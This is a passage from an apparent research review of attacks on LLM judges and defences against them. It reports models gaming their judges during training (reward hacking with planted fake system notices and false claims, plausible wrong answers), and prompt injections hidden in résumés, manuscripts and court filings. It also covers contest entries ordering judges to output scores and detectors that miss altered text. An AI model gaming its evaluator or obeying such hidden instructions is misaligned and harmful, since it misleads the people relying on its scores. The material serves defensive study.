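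The judge Qwen2.5-7B accepted the opener more often than the brace, but the model being trained wrote the brace nearly four times as often. The model therefore received rewards for the brace about three times as fast and exploited it first, from step 40. With the other judge, the model wrote the fake notice more often but exploited the bare claim first, because the judge accepted the claim three times as often. Training with that judge therefore favoured a plain falsehood (the bare claim) over an injected instruction (the fake notice).

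In 12 of the 36 main runs, the model came to exploit the judge. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited when wrong answers that fit the pattern and were accepted by the judge rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests. The pattern with the highest exposure was the first to be exploited in all 12 runs. The pattern with the highest false-positive rate was first in only six, and the one with the highest propensity was first in two.

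Exposure also gave a rough prediction of when exploitation would start. The main runs fit

first step of exploitation ≈ 281 ÷ exposure^1.03

For the lone brace, this gives an estimate of step 62 for the start of exploitation, with a 90% range from 33 to 117. Exploitation actually started at step 40, within the range but earlier than the central estimate, as it did in all six runs of this type.

The rate at which the judge wrongly accepts each pattern is enough to help an operator predict which patterns a model will exploit. In the core experiments, this false-positive rate ranks an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 93.7% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a much worse guide. On hard questions, the model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one run.

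Exposure doesn't predict what happens after the first exploit. Once most answers contain a lone brace, an answer with one earns no more reward than average. A pattern that the judge accepts more often can then replace the brace, as the opener did by the end of the run with Qwen2.5-7B. When Lyu and colleagues rejected the winning pattern by rule in two runs, the model exploited a different one only 10 and 20 steps later than it had exploited the original.

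### Why exploitation occurred only on hard questions

The model exploited the judge only on questions that it could rarely answer. The training method, GRPO, compares each answer with the seven others to the same question. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight, an accepted answer gets a weight of

√(7 × (1 − q) ÷ (8 × q))

On hard questions, the judges accepted about 20% of answers early in training, which gives a weight of about 1.9. On easy questions, they accepted about 64%, which gives 0.7. One accepted brace therefore changes the model more than twice as much on hard questions, where most other answers fail. On easy questions, honest attempts also earn rewards more often than many worthless answers do, so the rewards don't favour those worthless answers.

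The same comparison explains the one wrong prediction among the four runs with a blocked pattern. The predicted winner was the fake system notice, which the judge accepted 30% of the time. But the judge accepted 26% of the model's answers overall, so the notice had almost no advantage, and a different pattern won.

The study's main limitation is that Lyu and colleagues planted the patterns. Without planted examples, only 19 of 174,760 responses from their 1.5-billion-parameter model matched any of the 14 patterns. Even if the judge had accepted all 19, the exposure would have been about 0.03, and in the main runs the model exploited no pattern with an exposure below 1.92. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the model on examples of the patterns, which made up about a quarter of the data in the main runs and 3% to 3.8% in the smaller runs in the table. Without these examples, the model did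 not exploit the judge within 300 steps.

The experiments show which available error a small model exploits first, but not how often models find such errors on their own. Larger models sometimes do, as in the run that collapsed into reasoning openers. In another case described earlier, a model trained on a reasoning judge's verdicts learned to redefine the user's request in its own favour. Training can therefore produce an injection that no attacker wrote.

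### Wrong answers that become more convincing

The patterns in those runs would not fool a person. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a model instead learned to write plausible wrong answers. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without a reference answer, and was then trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou made the model answer with little reasoning, which kept its accuracy low.

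Before training, the judge accepted 96.4% of the right answers and 65.1% of the wrong ones. Since 20.9% of the answers were right, the share it accepted was

0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 ≈ 0.716

After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 93.8% of the answers, but only 20.2% were right. The gap between acceptance and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so it must be small when a model is usually right. When Qwen3-4B could reason at length, about 84% of its answers were right before training, and the gap after training was only 8.6 percentage points.

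The wrong answers also became more convincing to models that were not used in the training. Gemma-3-12B accepted 76% of wrong answers before and 92% after, and Llama-3.1-8B went from 48% to 57%. BITE's edits transferred less well, perhaps because different models are more likely to make the same mistakes about arithmetic than to favor the same formatting. The wrong answers that fooled the judge had become shorter on average, so padding did not make them more convincing.

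Rewarding correct answers instead of accepted ones removed the effect, so the judge's errors caused it. However, when Gemma-3-12B was both model and judge, acceptance rose without any gain in accuracy in only three of five runs, and did not rise in the other two.

The judges were small and wrote at most 256 tokens before scoring. Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of these problems by itself, and it accepted only about 1% of the wrong answers when it had to write its own answer first. The experiment is therefore better evidence about judging by appearance than about what a careful judge can do.

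### Choosing the best of many candidates

The same gap can appear without training. Zhou took 120 programming problems, had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each, and had the same model choose one. Hidden tests then checked whether the chosen program worked.

| | One program | Judge's favourite of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge accepts the program | about 47% | about 88% |
| Program passes the tests | 27% | 29% |

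Choosing from 16 programs nearly doubled the judge's approval but barely changed the share that worked. If the model can't solve a problem, all 16 programs are wrong, and more attempts only give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If the judge accepts each wrong program with a probability of 20%, independently of the others, it will accept at least one of the 16 about 97% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁶).

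A similar calculation applies to judges that give scores. Suppose each score is the candidate's true quality plus a random error, both normally distributed and independent. On average, the share of the winner's lead over the average candidate that comes from error is

σ_e² ÷ (σ_q² + σ_e²)

where σ_q is the spread of quality among the candidates and σ_e is the spread of the judge's errors. If the two spreads are equal, half of the lead is error. If quality varies only 0.3 times as much as the errors do, 92% of the lead is error. Choosing the highest score therefore also selects for the judge's mistakes, and the winner's score will usually overstate its quality.

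In this model, the winner is still better than the average candidate, and a good judge can make selection very useful. Subramanian gave judges 16 answers to each of 300 questions, with right and wrong answers in every set. A random choice would have been right 47.5% of the time. Using scores from 1 to 100, Opus 5.5 with reasoning ranked a right answer first on 90.7% of the questions, and Haiku 5.5 on 76.2%. Many of Zhou's programming problems, by contrast, had no right answer among the candidates.

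The scoring scale mattered more than the choice between these two judges. In an earlier run with scores from 1 to 6, Opus 5.5 gave the top score to about 10 of the 16 answers on average, and its success rate was only 67.3%. Haiku 5.5 gave the top score to 14 and did barely better than chance. Because so many answers tied, the choice of answer was largely random.

Selection can also happen before the operator sees any candidates. An author who can query the judge, or a similar model, may write 25 versions of an answer and submit only the one with the highest score, as BITE does. If four honest authors each submit their only draft, the operator receives five answers, one of which has already been through a selection that favours answers the judge overrates.

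## Attempts and tests on systems in use

An operator can't tell from a submitted answer how many drafts its author tried first. Hidden text is easier to find, because software can compare the text visible on a page with the text a program extracts from it. People have found hidden text in job applications, scientific manuscripts and court filings. There is much less evidence that this text changed any decision, and many of the systems it targets assess one document at a time rather than comparing candidates.

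### Job applications

Much like someone who submits a candidate response, a job applicant competes for one of a few places and can't see the other applicants' résumés. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched for prompt injections in 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment platform. A tool that matches applicants to jobs supplied 83,277 of them, dating from July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from employers' applicant-tracking systems and go back to July 2019.

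The main detector first uses fixed rules to pick out text that a person would probably not see, such as letters smaller than 4 points or almost the same colour as the background. GPT-5 then receives only those excerpts and classifies each one as an attempt to manipulate the screening or an accident of layout. A second, slower detector uses a model to compare the extracted text with images of the pages and find any text missing from the images.

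Both detectors produced valid results for 62,029 résumés, and the researchers checked some of these by hand.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Real attempts found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Main detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Second detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

These checks imply that about 86% of the résumés the main detector flagged contained real attempts. Zhang and colleagues used it alone on the whole collection, where it flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. They call this a conservative lower bound, although about one in seven of those résumés was probably a false alarm. In the group that both detectors processed, the main detector flagged 1.28%. Removing its false alarms and adding the attempts that only the second detector found gives about 1.17%, so the false alarms and missed attempts nearly cancel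 out.

The last row of the table is a larger source of uncertainty. Finding no attempts in 100 résumés is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% among the 61,151 that neither detector flagged, so the total could be several times the headline figure.

In 90.5% of the flagged résumés from the matching tool and 95.7% of those from the tracking systems, the hidden text contained no instruction, only material such as lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from a job advertisement. About 140 résumés, or roughly 1 in 1,400, contained a hidden instruction. Damianakis and Psounis's definition of prompt injection requires text that the model is meant to treat as an instruction, so only these résumés clearly qualify. Résumés already contained hidden keywords in 2019, when the likely target was ordinary keyword search.

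About 60% of the hidden instructions combined several tricks, and 28% were plain requests. Zhang and colleagues found no optimised injections. Applicants usually can't query an employer's system, so they would struggle to optimise an injection against it. The detector might also have missed some, because GPT-5 could have classified a meaningless string as a layout error.

In the tracking systems, the share of flagged résumés was 0.6% to 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. The number of flagged résumés in the matching tool kept growing, but only because applications increased faster than the rate fell. The rates don't support the quickly accelerating trend described in Duke University's announcement of the study, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*. Hidden instructions may be becoming more common, at about 1.1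 per 1,000 résumés in the newer collection and 0.4 per 1,000 in the older one, although the two collections also differ in where the résumés came from.

The study did not measure whether any of the hidden text worked. The résumés came without hiring decisions, and the researchers chose not to test attacks on live systems, partly to avoid harming applicants. Many screening systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education. This step may drop a hidden command but add a hidden skill to the applicant's profile. An operator could measure the effect by running its judge again on the flagged résumés with the hidden text removed.

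*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of when such text would help. In its laboratory experiment, adding subtle self-promotion to a résumé, without adding any qualifications, reliably improved an applicant's rank when the résumés were of similar quality and few applicants used it. The benefit shrank rapidly as more did. The simple model of judging predicts this decline, because equal shifts cancel out.

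If 1% of applicants inject prompts, independently of each other, an applicant who does so and is compared with nine others has a 91% chance of being the only one (0.99⁹). With 99 others, the chance is 37%. Injection is therefore still rare enough to benefit an applicant on a short list, if the employer's model responds to it at all.

Greenhouse, another hiring platform, told The Independent that 1% of applications contained "resume hacks", a category that includes AI prompts. Search Engine Journal reports that a Stanford researcher who was hiring a lab technician in July 2026 found several résumés with instructions in tiny white text for the AI to advance the applicant and, in some cases, not to mention the text.

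Companies also try to get AI assistants to recommend them. According to Search Engine Journal, Microsoft's security researchers reported in February 2026 that they had found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies by reviewing links in 60 days of email traffic. The companies' websites had a "Summarize with AI" button that opened an assistant with a prompt requesting a summary and telling the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores that instruction, it may favour the company when a user later asks for a recommendation. This is a direct injection, unlike the text in a résumé, because the instruction arrives in the user's own message. The count doesn't measure how often an assistant stored the instruction or changed a recommendation because of it.

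### A contest that rewarded disagreement

The contest "LLMs: You Can't Please Them All", held on the data-science competition platform Kaggle, invited people to attack LLM judges openly. According to Maloyan and Namiot, entrants submitted short essays, several LLM judges scored them, and entries did better the more the judges disagreed. The organisers wanted to know whether someone could get one judge to give an inflated score that the others did not.

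The winning entry, which scored 30.010, opened with a long string of rare words, followed by orders to ignore the essay and output a score. Maloyan and Namiot suggest that the rare words overloaded the judges. But the orders also gave two different scores, one at the bottom of the scale and one much higher, and judges that followed different orders would disagree, as the contest required. Other leading entries also included orders to output particular scores. Some used code blocks or odd formatting to separate the order from the essay, and some presented it as a message from the system.

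Unlike the contest entrants, an applicant or author who wants to be chosen has to raise most of the judges' scores, and often has to hide the attack from human readers as well. If two judges score essays from 0 to 9, an essay that gets a 9 from one and a 0 from the other is ideal for the contest, but its average of 4.5 would lose to an honest essay that gets a 7 from both. The contest entrants also didn't have to beat a rival essay in the same prompt.

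The contest is therefore good evidence that people can write text that changes the scores of some LLM judges, but weak evidence about whether the same text would win a comparison between responses.

According to Starlog's *Building a Prompt-Injection-Proof AI Judge with Dual-LLM Privilege Separation*, a team at NEBULA:FOG, a 2026 hackathon, hid a request for 100 points in its slides. The live AI judge detected the request, mocked the team and still scored the demo fairly. This is a single anecdote from a secondary source.

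### Hidden prompts in scientific manuscripts

An AI reviewer is normally a pointwise judge because it assesses papers one at a time, even though they compete for a limited number of places. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that authors had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in manuscripts on the preprint site arXiv. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified 18 such manuscripts. The hidden instructions ranged from one-line requests for a positive review to detailed evaluation frameworks that would lead to one.

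Some authors defended themselves, and one argued that the text was a trap for reviewers who secretly let an AI do their work. According to Search Engine Journal, Lin rejected this defence because the instructions consistently favoured the authors. A trap could simply have told the AI not to review the paper.

The true number of such manuscripts is probably higher than 18. Lin searched for likely phrases and could have missed manuscripts with unusual wording. Authors could also include the text in the copy sent to reviewers but not in the public version.

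Like some authors, the organisers of NeurIPS 2026, a large machine-learning conference, have hidden instructions in papers, according to The Transmitter. The instructions, in papers sent out for review, tell a language model to use certain telltale phrases, so that the organisers can catch reviewers who break the ban on uploading papers to chatbots. If one of those phrases appears in a review, it is strong evidence that hidden text changed a model's output in a real review process. Counting manuscripts that contain hidden instructions can't provide such evidence, and neither can a favourable review of a paper with a hidden request for praise, because the review might have been favourable anyway.

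Some of the hidden texts found on arXiv may have had no effect. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one that asked for a positive review without any negatives. The model did not follow the request to leave out negatives. It gave a very high rating, but would have done so without the hidden text too. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) found acceptance scores of up to 100% with simple injections, but many models already leaned towards acceptance more than 95% of the time without them, which left little room for an injection to raise their scores.

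A larger experiment, published in the journal *Scientometrics* in July 2026, avoids part of this problem. According to Search Engine Journal, Federico Torrielli and other researchers in Turin tested five kinds of hidden instruction at three places in 100 real papers and collected 42,000 outputs from ChatGPT and Gemini. The table shows how often four of the five kinds succeeded.

| Hidden instruction | ChatGPT | Gemini |
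| --- | --- | --- |
| Write a positive review | over 98% | over 98% |
| Refuse to review the paper | over 98% | over 98% |
| Send the reviewer to an outside web address | over 98% | over 98% |
| Mark the review with lookalike letters from another alphabet | 94.27% | 88.17% |

The result for positive reviews is hard to interpret, since the models might have praised many of the papers anyway. The other three show much more clearly that the hidden text controlled the output, because a chatbot would hardly ever refuse an ordinary paper, send the reviewer to that address or use Cyrillic letters by chance. *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, an earlier version of the study, gave lower rates of 78% for ChatGPT and 86% for Gemini, and found that instructions near the start of a document had more influence.

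The researchers ran the reviews themselves, using real papers and widely used chatbots. No conference accepted or rejected a paper because of these reviews.

Other recent tests found much more resistance. Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran about 40,000 grading trials for *This is an Excellent Paper* and found negligible effects on most frontier models. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro, which was vulnerable to wordy injections at the beginning or in the middle of longer papers. Older and smaller models such as GPT-4o mini were highly susceptible. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested injections hidden with a doctored font. For GPT-4o-mini and the Gemini family, the attack lifted 65% to 76% of low-scoring papers above the acceptance threshold, while the GPT-5 family was far more resistant.

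The high rates from Turin and the negligible effects on grades may differ partly because they are measures of different things. A model can follow an instruction to add a strange letter to a review without changing its assessment of the paper. Differences in wording, placement and model version could also matter.

The operator's prompt may also make a difference. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) added a command to exam essays and graded them with a simple, unprotected prompt. Every essay gained between 2 and 16 points on a 27-point scale, with an average gain of 6.43. A gain of that size could easily change an essay's rank among the others, although the model never compared two essays directly.

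### Two court filings

Mondaq reports that in a 2026 court case, two lawyers in Brazil hid an instruction telling a labour court's AI to treat their filing lightly and not to challenge the attached documents. Galileu, the AI system that Brazilian labour courts use, detected the instruction and kept it from reaching the model. The lawyers were fined about US$16,000, a tenth of the sum at stake.

In Connecticut, a man representing himself hid tiny white text in a motion telling any AI model that reviewed it to agree with it. The state's courts don't use AI to read filings, so the instruction had no model to influence. It was discovered only because a court worker noticed odd white space on the page, according to Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case*. The man said he had been auditing the court for AI use. The judge held that "the wrong lies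 in the attempt" and made him file on paper and in person from then on.

Better formatting might have kept that text hidden, so known cases probably overrepresent careless attempts. They are also weak evidence of how often attempts fail, because successful ones may go unnoticed.

### Tests on judging services

Li and colleagues, who developed the RobustJudge framework, tested attacks on two versions of PAI-Judge, a commercial evaluation service from Alibaba Cloud. The service scores answers from 0 to 10 on accuracy, fluency, consistency, relevance and helpfulness, and also gives an overall score. Alibaba doesn't disclose the underlying models, the prompts or any defences.

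Five standard handwritten attacks and the usual version of PAIR, the automatic rewriting method, changed the scores only slightly. Li and colleagues then had a small language model repeatedly revise a flawed answer in response to the service's scores, without fixing the errors. This didn't reliably raise the scores either. The scores changed a lot only when the researchers also added long, repetitive text unrelated to the task.

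The effect varied erratically with total length. The standard version's average sub-score ranged from about 3 to 8 and its overall score from about 4 to 8, with both near 8 at 2,000 characters. On the Plus version, the average sub-score reached almost 9 at about 610 characters, but the overall score fell to about 1 at two other lengths before reaching 8 at 2,000. An attacker who can see the scores could pick a length that works, but one with only one try could end up with a worse score than before.

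All these numbers come from one flawed answer. They show that a commercial service could give it a high score after an attack, but not how often this would happen with other answers. If Li and colleagues scored each length only once, some of the swings may also be random variation. The service scored the answer on its own, so the test doesn't show whether the padded answer would beat a good one.

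No More Marking, a company that runs pairwise judging of school essays, tested direct comparisons. It added two invented experts to the judge's prompt, who both preferred the story that human judges had rated lower. The model changed 75% of its original decisions to match the experts, and its agreement with the human judges fell to 15%. A pupil couldn't carry out this attack, because the company put the claims in its own prompt and knew which story was weaker. The model may also have had good reason to trust experts quoted by the operator, whereas the same claims inside a pupil's story would not have had that authority.

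## Experiments with defences

An operator can screen candidates before the judge reads them, change the prompt or the candidates' text, train the judge to ignore injections, or change how its verdicts decide the winner. Researchers have tested all four approaches, but often with fixed injections, and often on tasks where the model doesn't choose among candidates.

### Detecting altered candidates

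A known-answer check tests whether a text overrides a model's instructions. The operator tells a model to repeat a secret phrase and ignore the text after it, then adds the candidate response. If the phrase is missing from the reply, the operator treats the candidate as altered. Shi and colleagues ran this check with Mistral-7B on responses containing JudgeDeceiver's sequences. It raised no false alarms on 1,000 clean responses, but it missed nine of ten altered responses on MT-Bench and all ten on LLMBar. The model usually still repeated the phrase, probably because JudgeDeceiver had tuned the sequences to change the letter in a verdict, and the check involves no verdict.

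A perplexity filter rejects text with a high average surprise per token. A short injection barely changes the average of a long answer. If an answer has 200 tokens with an average surprise of 2, and the attacker adds 20 tokens with an average of 8, the overall average rises only to about 2.5. A windowed filter therefore measures the average over short stretches and rejects the answer if any stretch scores too high. Shi and colleagues used windows of 10 tokens and set each threshold to flag at most 1% of a sample of clean responses. The table shows the share of altered responses that the filters missed.

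| Judge | Whole response, MT-Bench | Whole response, LLMBar | Windowed, MT-Bench | Windowed, LLMBar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 60% | 40% | 70% |
| Openchat-3.5 | 70% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Llama-2-7B | 60% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Llama-3-8B | 80% | 70% | 70% | 90% |

Each figure comes from only ten altered responses, so a measured rate of 40% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The totals are more reliable, and they show no overall benefit from windows: the ordinary filter missed 52 of 80 altered responses and the windowed filter missed 55. Responses without injections also contain unusual stretches, such as names or code, and a threshold that lets those through will also let through many injections.

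Li and colleagues tested both kinds of filter on machine translations. They also tested a second language model that they asked to identify attacks. Their results imply that 59.7% of attacks succeeded without a defence.

| Detector | Attacks that still succeeded | Relative fall in attack success | Clean answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity filter | 27.7% | 54% | 57% |
| Windowed perplexity filter | 21.7% | 64% | 60% |
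| Second language model | 27.3% | 54% | 33% |

The perplexity filters did little better than rejecting answers at random, since they cut successful attacks and clean answers by about the same proportion. The second model distinguished attacks from clean answers, but it needed one extra call per answer and still rejected a third of the clean answers. These rejection rates may be very rough, because the reported averages and spreads would fit as few as five clean answers for each of the six translation directions.

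### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

Even a much better filter produces mostly false alarms when few candidates are altered. If a share r of candidates is altered, and the detector catches a share d of those and wrongly flags a share f of the clean ones, then

share of flags that are correct = r × d ÷ (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

Suppose the detector catches 35% of altered candidates, as Shi and colleagues' ordinary perplexity filter did overall, and wrongly flags 1% of unaltered ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 candidates.

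| Altered candidates | Caught | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 (10%) | 350 | 90 | 80% |
| 100 (1%) | 35 | 99 | 26% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 3 or 4 | 100 | 3% |

About 1% of the résumés that Zhang and colleagues studied contained hidden text, as in the second row, and about 1 in 1,400 contained hidden instructions, slightly fewer than in the last row. Their detector did much better than the one in this example. About 86% of its flags were correct, so it must have wrongly flagged less than 0.2% of clean résumés. The rate was probably this low because honest applicants rarely hide text.

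A threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate can also produce a higher one. On MT-Bench, Shi and colleagues' ordinary filter for Mistral-7B flagged 3.4% of clean responses and half of the altered ones. If 1% of candidates were altered, only about 13% of its flags would be correct.

How much false alarms matter depends on what the operator does next. In best-of-N sampling, dropping one good answer out of 16 does little harm. Rejecting a job applicant for cheating is serious, so a person would need to check each flag. The chance of at least one false alarm also grows with the number of honest candidates, from 1% for one to 10% for ten and 63% for a hundred.

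False alarms also add up when a detector has to check a long document in pieces. *SafeReview* (Xin, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested PromptGuard 2, a small detector that reads at most 512 tokens at once, on scientific papers of about 10,000 tokens. The researchers had to cut each paper into roughly 25 overlapping pieces, and they flagged the paper if any piece looked like an injection. If each piece of a clean paper had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the detector would flag about 22% of clean papers.

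Xin and colleagues gave the lowest rating to every paper the detector flagged. Under attack, the system accepted only 10.6% of the papers that should have been rejected, but it also rejected 88.1% of the good ones. The researchers call this severe over-blocking. However, the good papers seem to have carried injections too, since an undefended reviewer rejected fewer of them under attack. If so, many of the flags were correct, and these two rates don't measure how often the detector would flag a clean paper.

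### Changing the prompt or the text

Li and colleagues also tested five defences that need no extra model calls. Delimiters mark where a candidate starts and ends, an instruction after the candidate repeats the task, and a warning tells the judge to ignore any instructions in the candidate. StruQ normally trains a model to use separate fields for instructions and data, but the researchers only adapted its formatting and removed reserved markers from the candidates. Re-tokenisation splits words into different tokens than usual, which can disrupt an attack that depends on an exact sequence of tokens.

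| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Clean performance kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59.7% | 100% |
| Delimiters | 61.1% | 93.4% |
| Closing instruction | 63.8% | 92.2% |
| Warning | 61.8% | 93.0% |
| Adapted StruQ | 59.8% | 84.1% |
| Re-tokenisation | 16.8% | 29.7% |

The first three defences did not reduce the success rate. Adapted StruQ reduced it slightly, from about 66% in its own comparison without a defence. Re-tokenisation stopped most attacks but also changed most of the judge's scores for clean answers. A judge that can no longer read the answers properly is less affected by attacks, but it is also less able to recognise a good translation.

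To compare defences, Li and colleagues averaged the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of clean performance lost. The second language model had the lowest combined risk, at 30.3%. But using no defence would give 29.9% (half of 59.7%), slightly better than any of the eight defences. The measure also gives attacks and clean answers equal weight. If only one candidate in a hundred carries an injection, the average greatly understates the harm of rejecting a third of clean answers.

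Xin and colleagues found that adding a warning to the reviewer's system prompt only slightly reduced the share of bad papers it accepted under attack, from 48.3% to 43.6%. Markers and explicit instructions worked much better in Panthi and colleagues' test of 2026 frontier models, but only against harmless remarks.

### Training the model

SecAlign trains a model to prefer the right reaction to an injection. Each training example contains a legitimate task, some data with an injection in it, and two replies. The preferred reply y⁺ does the task and the rejected reply y⁻ obeys the injection. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then minimises

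L = −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where r(y) = β × log(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y))

Here π(y) is the probability the model being trained gives to reply y, π_ref(y) is that probability before training, β is a constant, and σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The model can only learn from the injections in its training examples, so a new kind of injection may still work.

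SafeReview tries to solve this by training an attacker as well. The defender is DeepReviewer-14B, an open model that reviews scientific papers, and the first attacker is Qwen3-4B. Each round has two stages:

1. The attacker writes eight injections for each paper. Reinforcement learning rewards those that raise the average of four ratings by the reviewer.
2. The improved attacker writes new injections, and the reviewer assesses each paper with and without one. DPO trains the reviewer to give the attacked paper the review it gave the clean paper.

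The next attacker then trains against the improved reviewer. No person has to label the reviews, but the method only teaches the reviewer to ignore injections and doesn't correct a bad review of a clean paper.

Xin and colleagues trained on 500 papers from one conference and tested on 1,286 from another. The table shows what share of the conference's rejected papers the AI reviewer would have accepted.

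| Attacker | Undefended reviewer | One round of training | SafeReview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.1% | not reported | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 40.5% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.4% | 46.6% | 45.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.6% | 40.6% | 37.0% |

SafeReview removed about half of the damage. Against the two Qwen attackers, most of that improvement came from the first round of training, and repeated training added only one to two points. Training didn't make reviews of clean papers worse. SafeReview wrongly rejected 36.7% of good clean papers, compared with 45.9% for the original model.

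The order of papers matters more for choosing among them than the accept-or-reject decision does. Under attack by Qwen3-4B, the correlation between the reviewer's ranking and the ranking by human scores was 0.354 without a defence and 0.409 with SafeReview. SafeReview's correlation was slightly lower on clean papers (0.391) than under attack, so some of these differences are probably noise. All of these correlations are weak, so even an unattacked reviewer often puts papers in the wrong order.

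Xin and colleagues report identical figures for SecAlign and for one round of their own training, so the SecAlign figures may not come from an independent test. Their training procedure also updates the reviewer last, and they tested all the reviewers against the same three attackers, so the comparison doesn't show what an attacker trained against the finished SafeReview model could do.

Training also requires access to the judge's weights, so an operator who uses a commercial model usually can't train it this way. The attacks did transfer to commercial models. Injections written by the trained attacker raised the average rating given by Gemini 3 Flash from 5.24 to 7.41, while the average given by GPT-5.4 rose only from 5.56 to 6.17.

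### Comparing candidates or scoring them separately

Zheng and colleagues' rule has the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders and calls the pair a tie if the verdict changes. This produces few ties when the judge has hardly any position bias. On JudgeBench's difficult questions, Subramanian found that swapping the answers changed 1.4% to 2.6% of verdicts by GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5 with reasoning, but 29.3% of verdicts by Haiku 5.5, so Haiku would often fail to pick a winner under the rule. The rule also stops few strong attacks, since JudgeDeceiver won at least 79% of pairs in both orders on each of its four judges.

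Scoring each candidate in its own prompt (pointwise judging) removes position bias and prevents an injection in one candidate from affecting how the judge reads the others. In the first comparison with pairwise judging, however, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, searched for short phrases that would raise the score of any text and found that pointwise judges were much more vulnerable to them than pairwise judges. Li and colleagues reached the same conclusion, but they defined a successful attack differently for the two formats.

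Subramanian's test is fairer because it uses the same models, injection and definition of success for both formats. The pointwise version used a checklist. A judge answered six general yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it followed the instructions, and three to six questions that Haiku 5.5 had written for that request without seeing the responses. With m questions, the score is

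score = (1 ÷ m) × Σⱼ log(pⱼ ÷ (1 − pⱼ))

where pⱼ is the judge's probability that the answer to question j is yes. An injection that affects only some questions has a smaller effect on the average. If it raises two of ten terms by 6, the score rises by 1.2. An injection that affects every term by the same amount loses none of its force.

The table shows how often a note to the evaluator reversed a correct verdict for some of the 14 typed decision models.

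| Judge | Pairwise comparison | Checklist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mercury-Decide | 49.0% | 19.8% |
| Clef-flash | 40.4% | 16.7% |
| Kev-4B | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| Jev 1.14 | 23.3% | 4.9% |
| Span-02 | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| d1 | 4.2% | 9.6% |
| DReX-Max | 0.0% | 0.4% |

The checklist lowered the rate for ten of the 14 models, and the average fell from 18.4% to 10.7%. This doesn't prove that separate scoring is safer in general, because the note claimed that its response should win a comparison, which makes less sense in a prompt with only one response. A fake system message reversed 21.7% of DReX-Max's correct verdicts with the checklist, up from 5.1% in direct comparisons. A plain claim to be correct reversed 25.3% of Kev-4B's verdicts when it gave each response a single overall score. Whether separate scoring is safer therefore depends on the model, the injection and how the judge computes the score.

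Without attacks, checklists significantly improved accuracy mainly for the weaker decision models. Writing them costs about $0.16 per 1,000 requests, plus the cost of judging each response separately.

### What separate scoring loses

A bigger drawback of separate scoring is that many candidates tie. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different values and gave both answers the same score in 67% of comparisons, while the reference scores tied in 16%. GPT-5's choices achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved.

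In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, Landesberg compared the two formats directly.

| Format | Ties | Share of the possible improvement achieved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 61.2% |

GPT-5 could often tell which of two answers was better even when it had scored them separately and given them the same score. In ties where the reference preferred one answer, direct comparison nearly always produced a verdict, and it chose the better answer 78.5% of the time. The overall results look better partly because the test included 500 pairs with a deliberately unhelpful answer. Direct comparison also did not always help in tests with four candidates.

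Ties make small attacks more valuable. If four answers share the top score and the software chooses at random, each wins 25% of the time. An injection that raises one answer's score by a point makes it win every time. A small increase might be enough for an average answer to win, but an absurd one would need a much larger increase.

A finer scale can reduce ties. When Subramanian replaced the 6-point scale with a 100-point one and told the judges to use the whole range, on average only two to four of the 16 answers shared the top score. Landesberg's results show that a 100-point scale alone does not guarantee fewer ties.

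### Reference answers, true and false

An operator can have a strong model answer the question before it sees any candidates, so that no candidate can influence its answer. A second, cheaper judge then only has to check whether each candidate's final answer agrees with that one.

Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write the references. On JudgeBench, this raised Kev-4B's accuracy from 66.6% to 88.0%, and 11 of the 14 decision models reached at least 90.3%. On questions with 16 candidate answers and a single correct result, all 14 models chose a correct answer 87% to 93% of the time. GPT-5.6 with reasoning reached 91.2% when it scored the candidates itself, at a cost of $0.083 per question. One reference and 16 calls to Jev cost $0.005. References also removed most of the bias towards longer answers.

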